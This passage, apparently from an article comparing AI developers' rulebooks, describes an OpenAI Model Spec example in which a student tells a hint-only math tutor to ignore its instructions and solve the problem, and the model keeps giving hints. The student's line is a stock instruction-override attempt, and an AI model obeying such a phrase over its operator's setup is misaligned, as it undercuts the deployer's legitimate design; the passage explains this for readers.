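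Neither set of rules lets the user decide everything. In one Model Spec example, a company has built a mathematics tutor and told the model to give hints instead of complete answers. When a student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem for him, OpenAI wants the model to keep giving hints. If the student with the essay were using a similar tutor from her school, it would coach her whether she wanted a certificate or a career in journalism.
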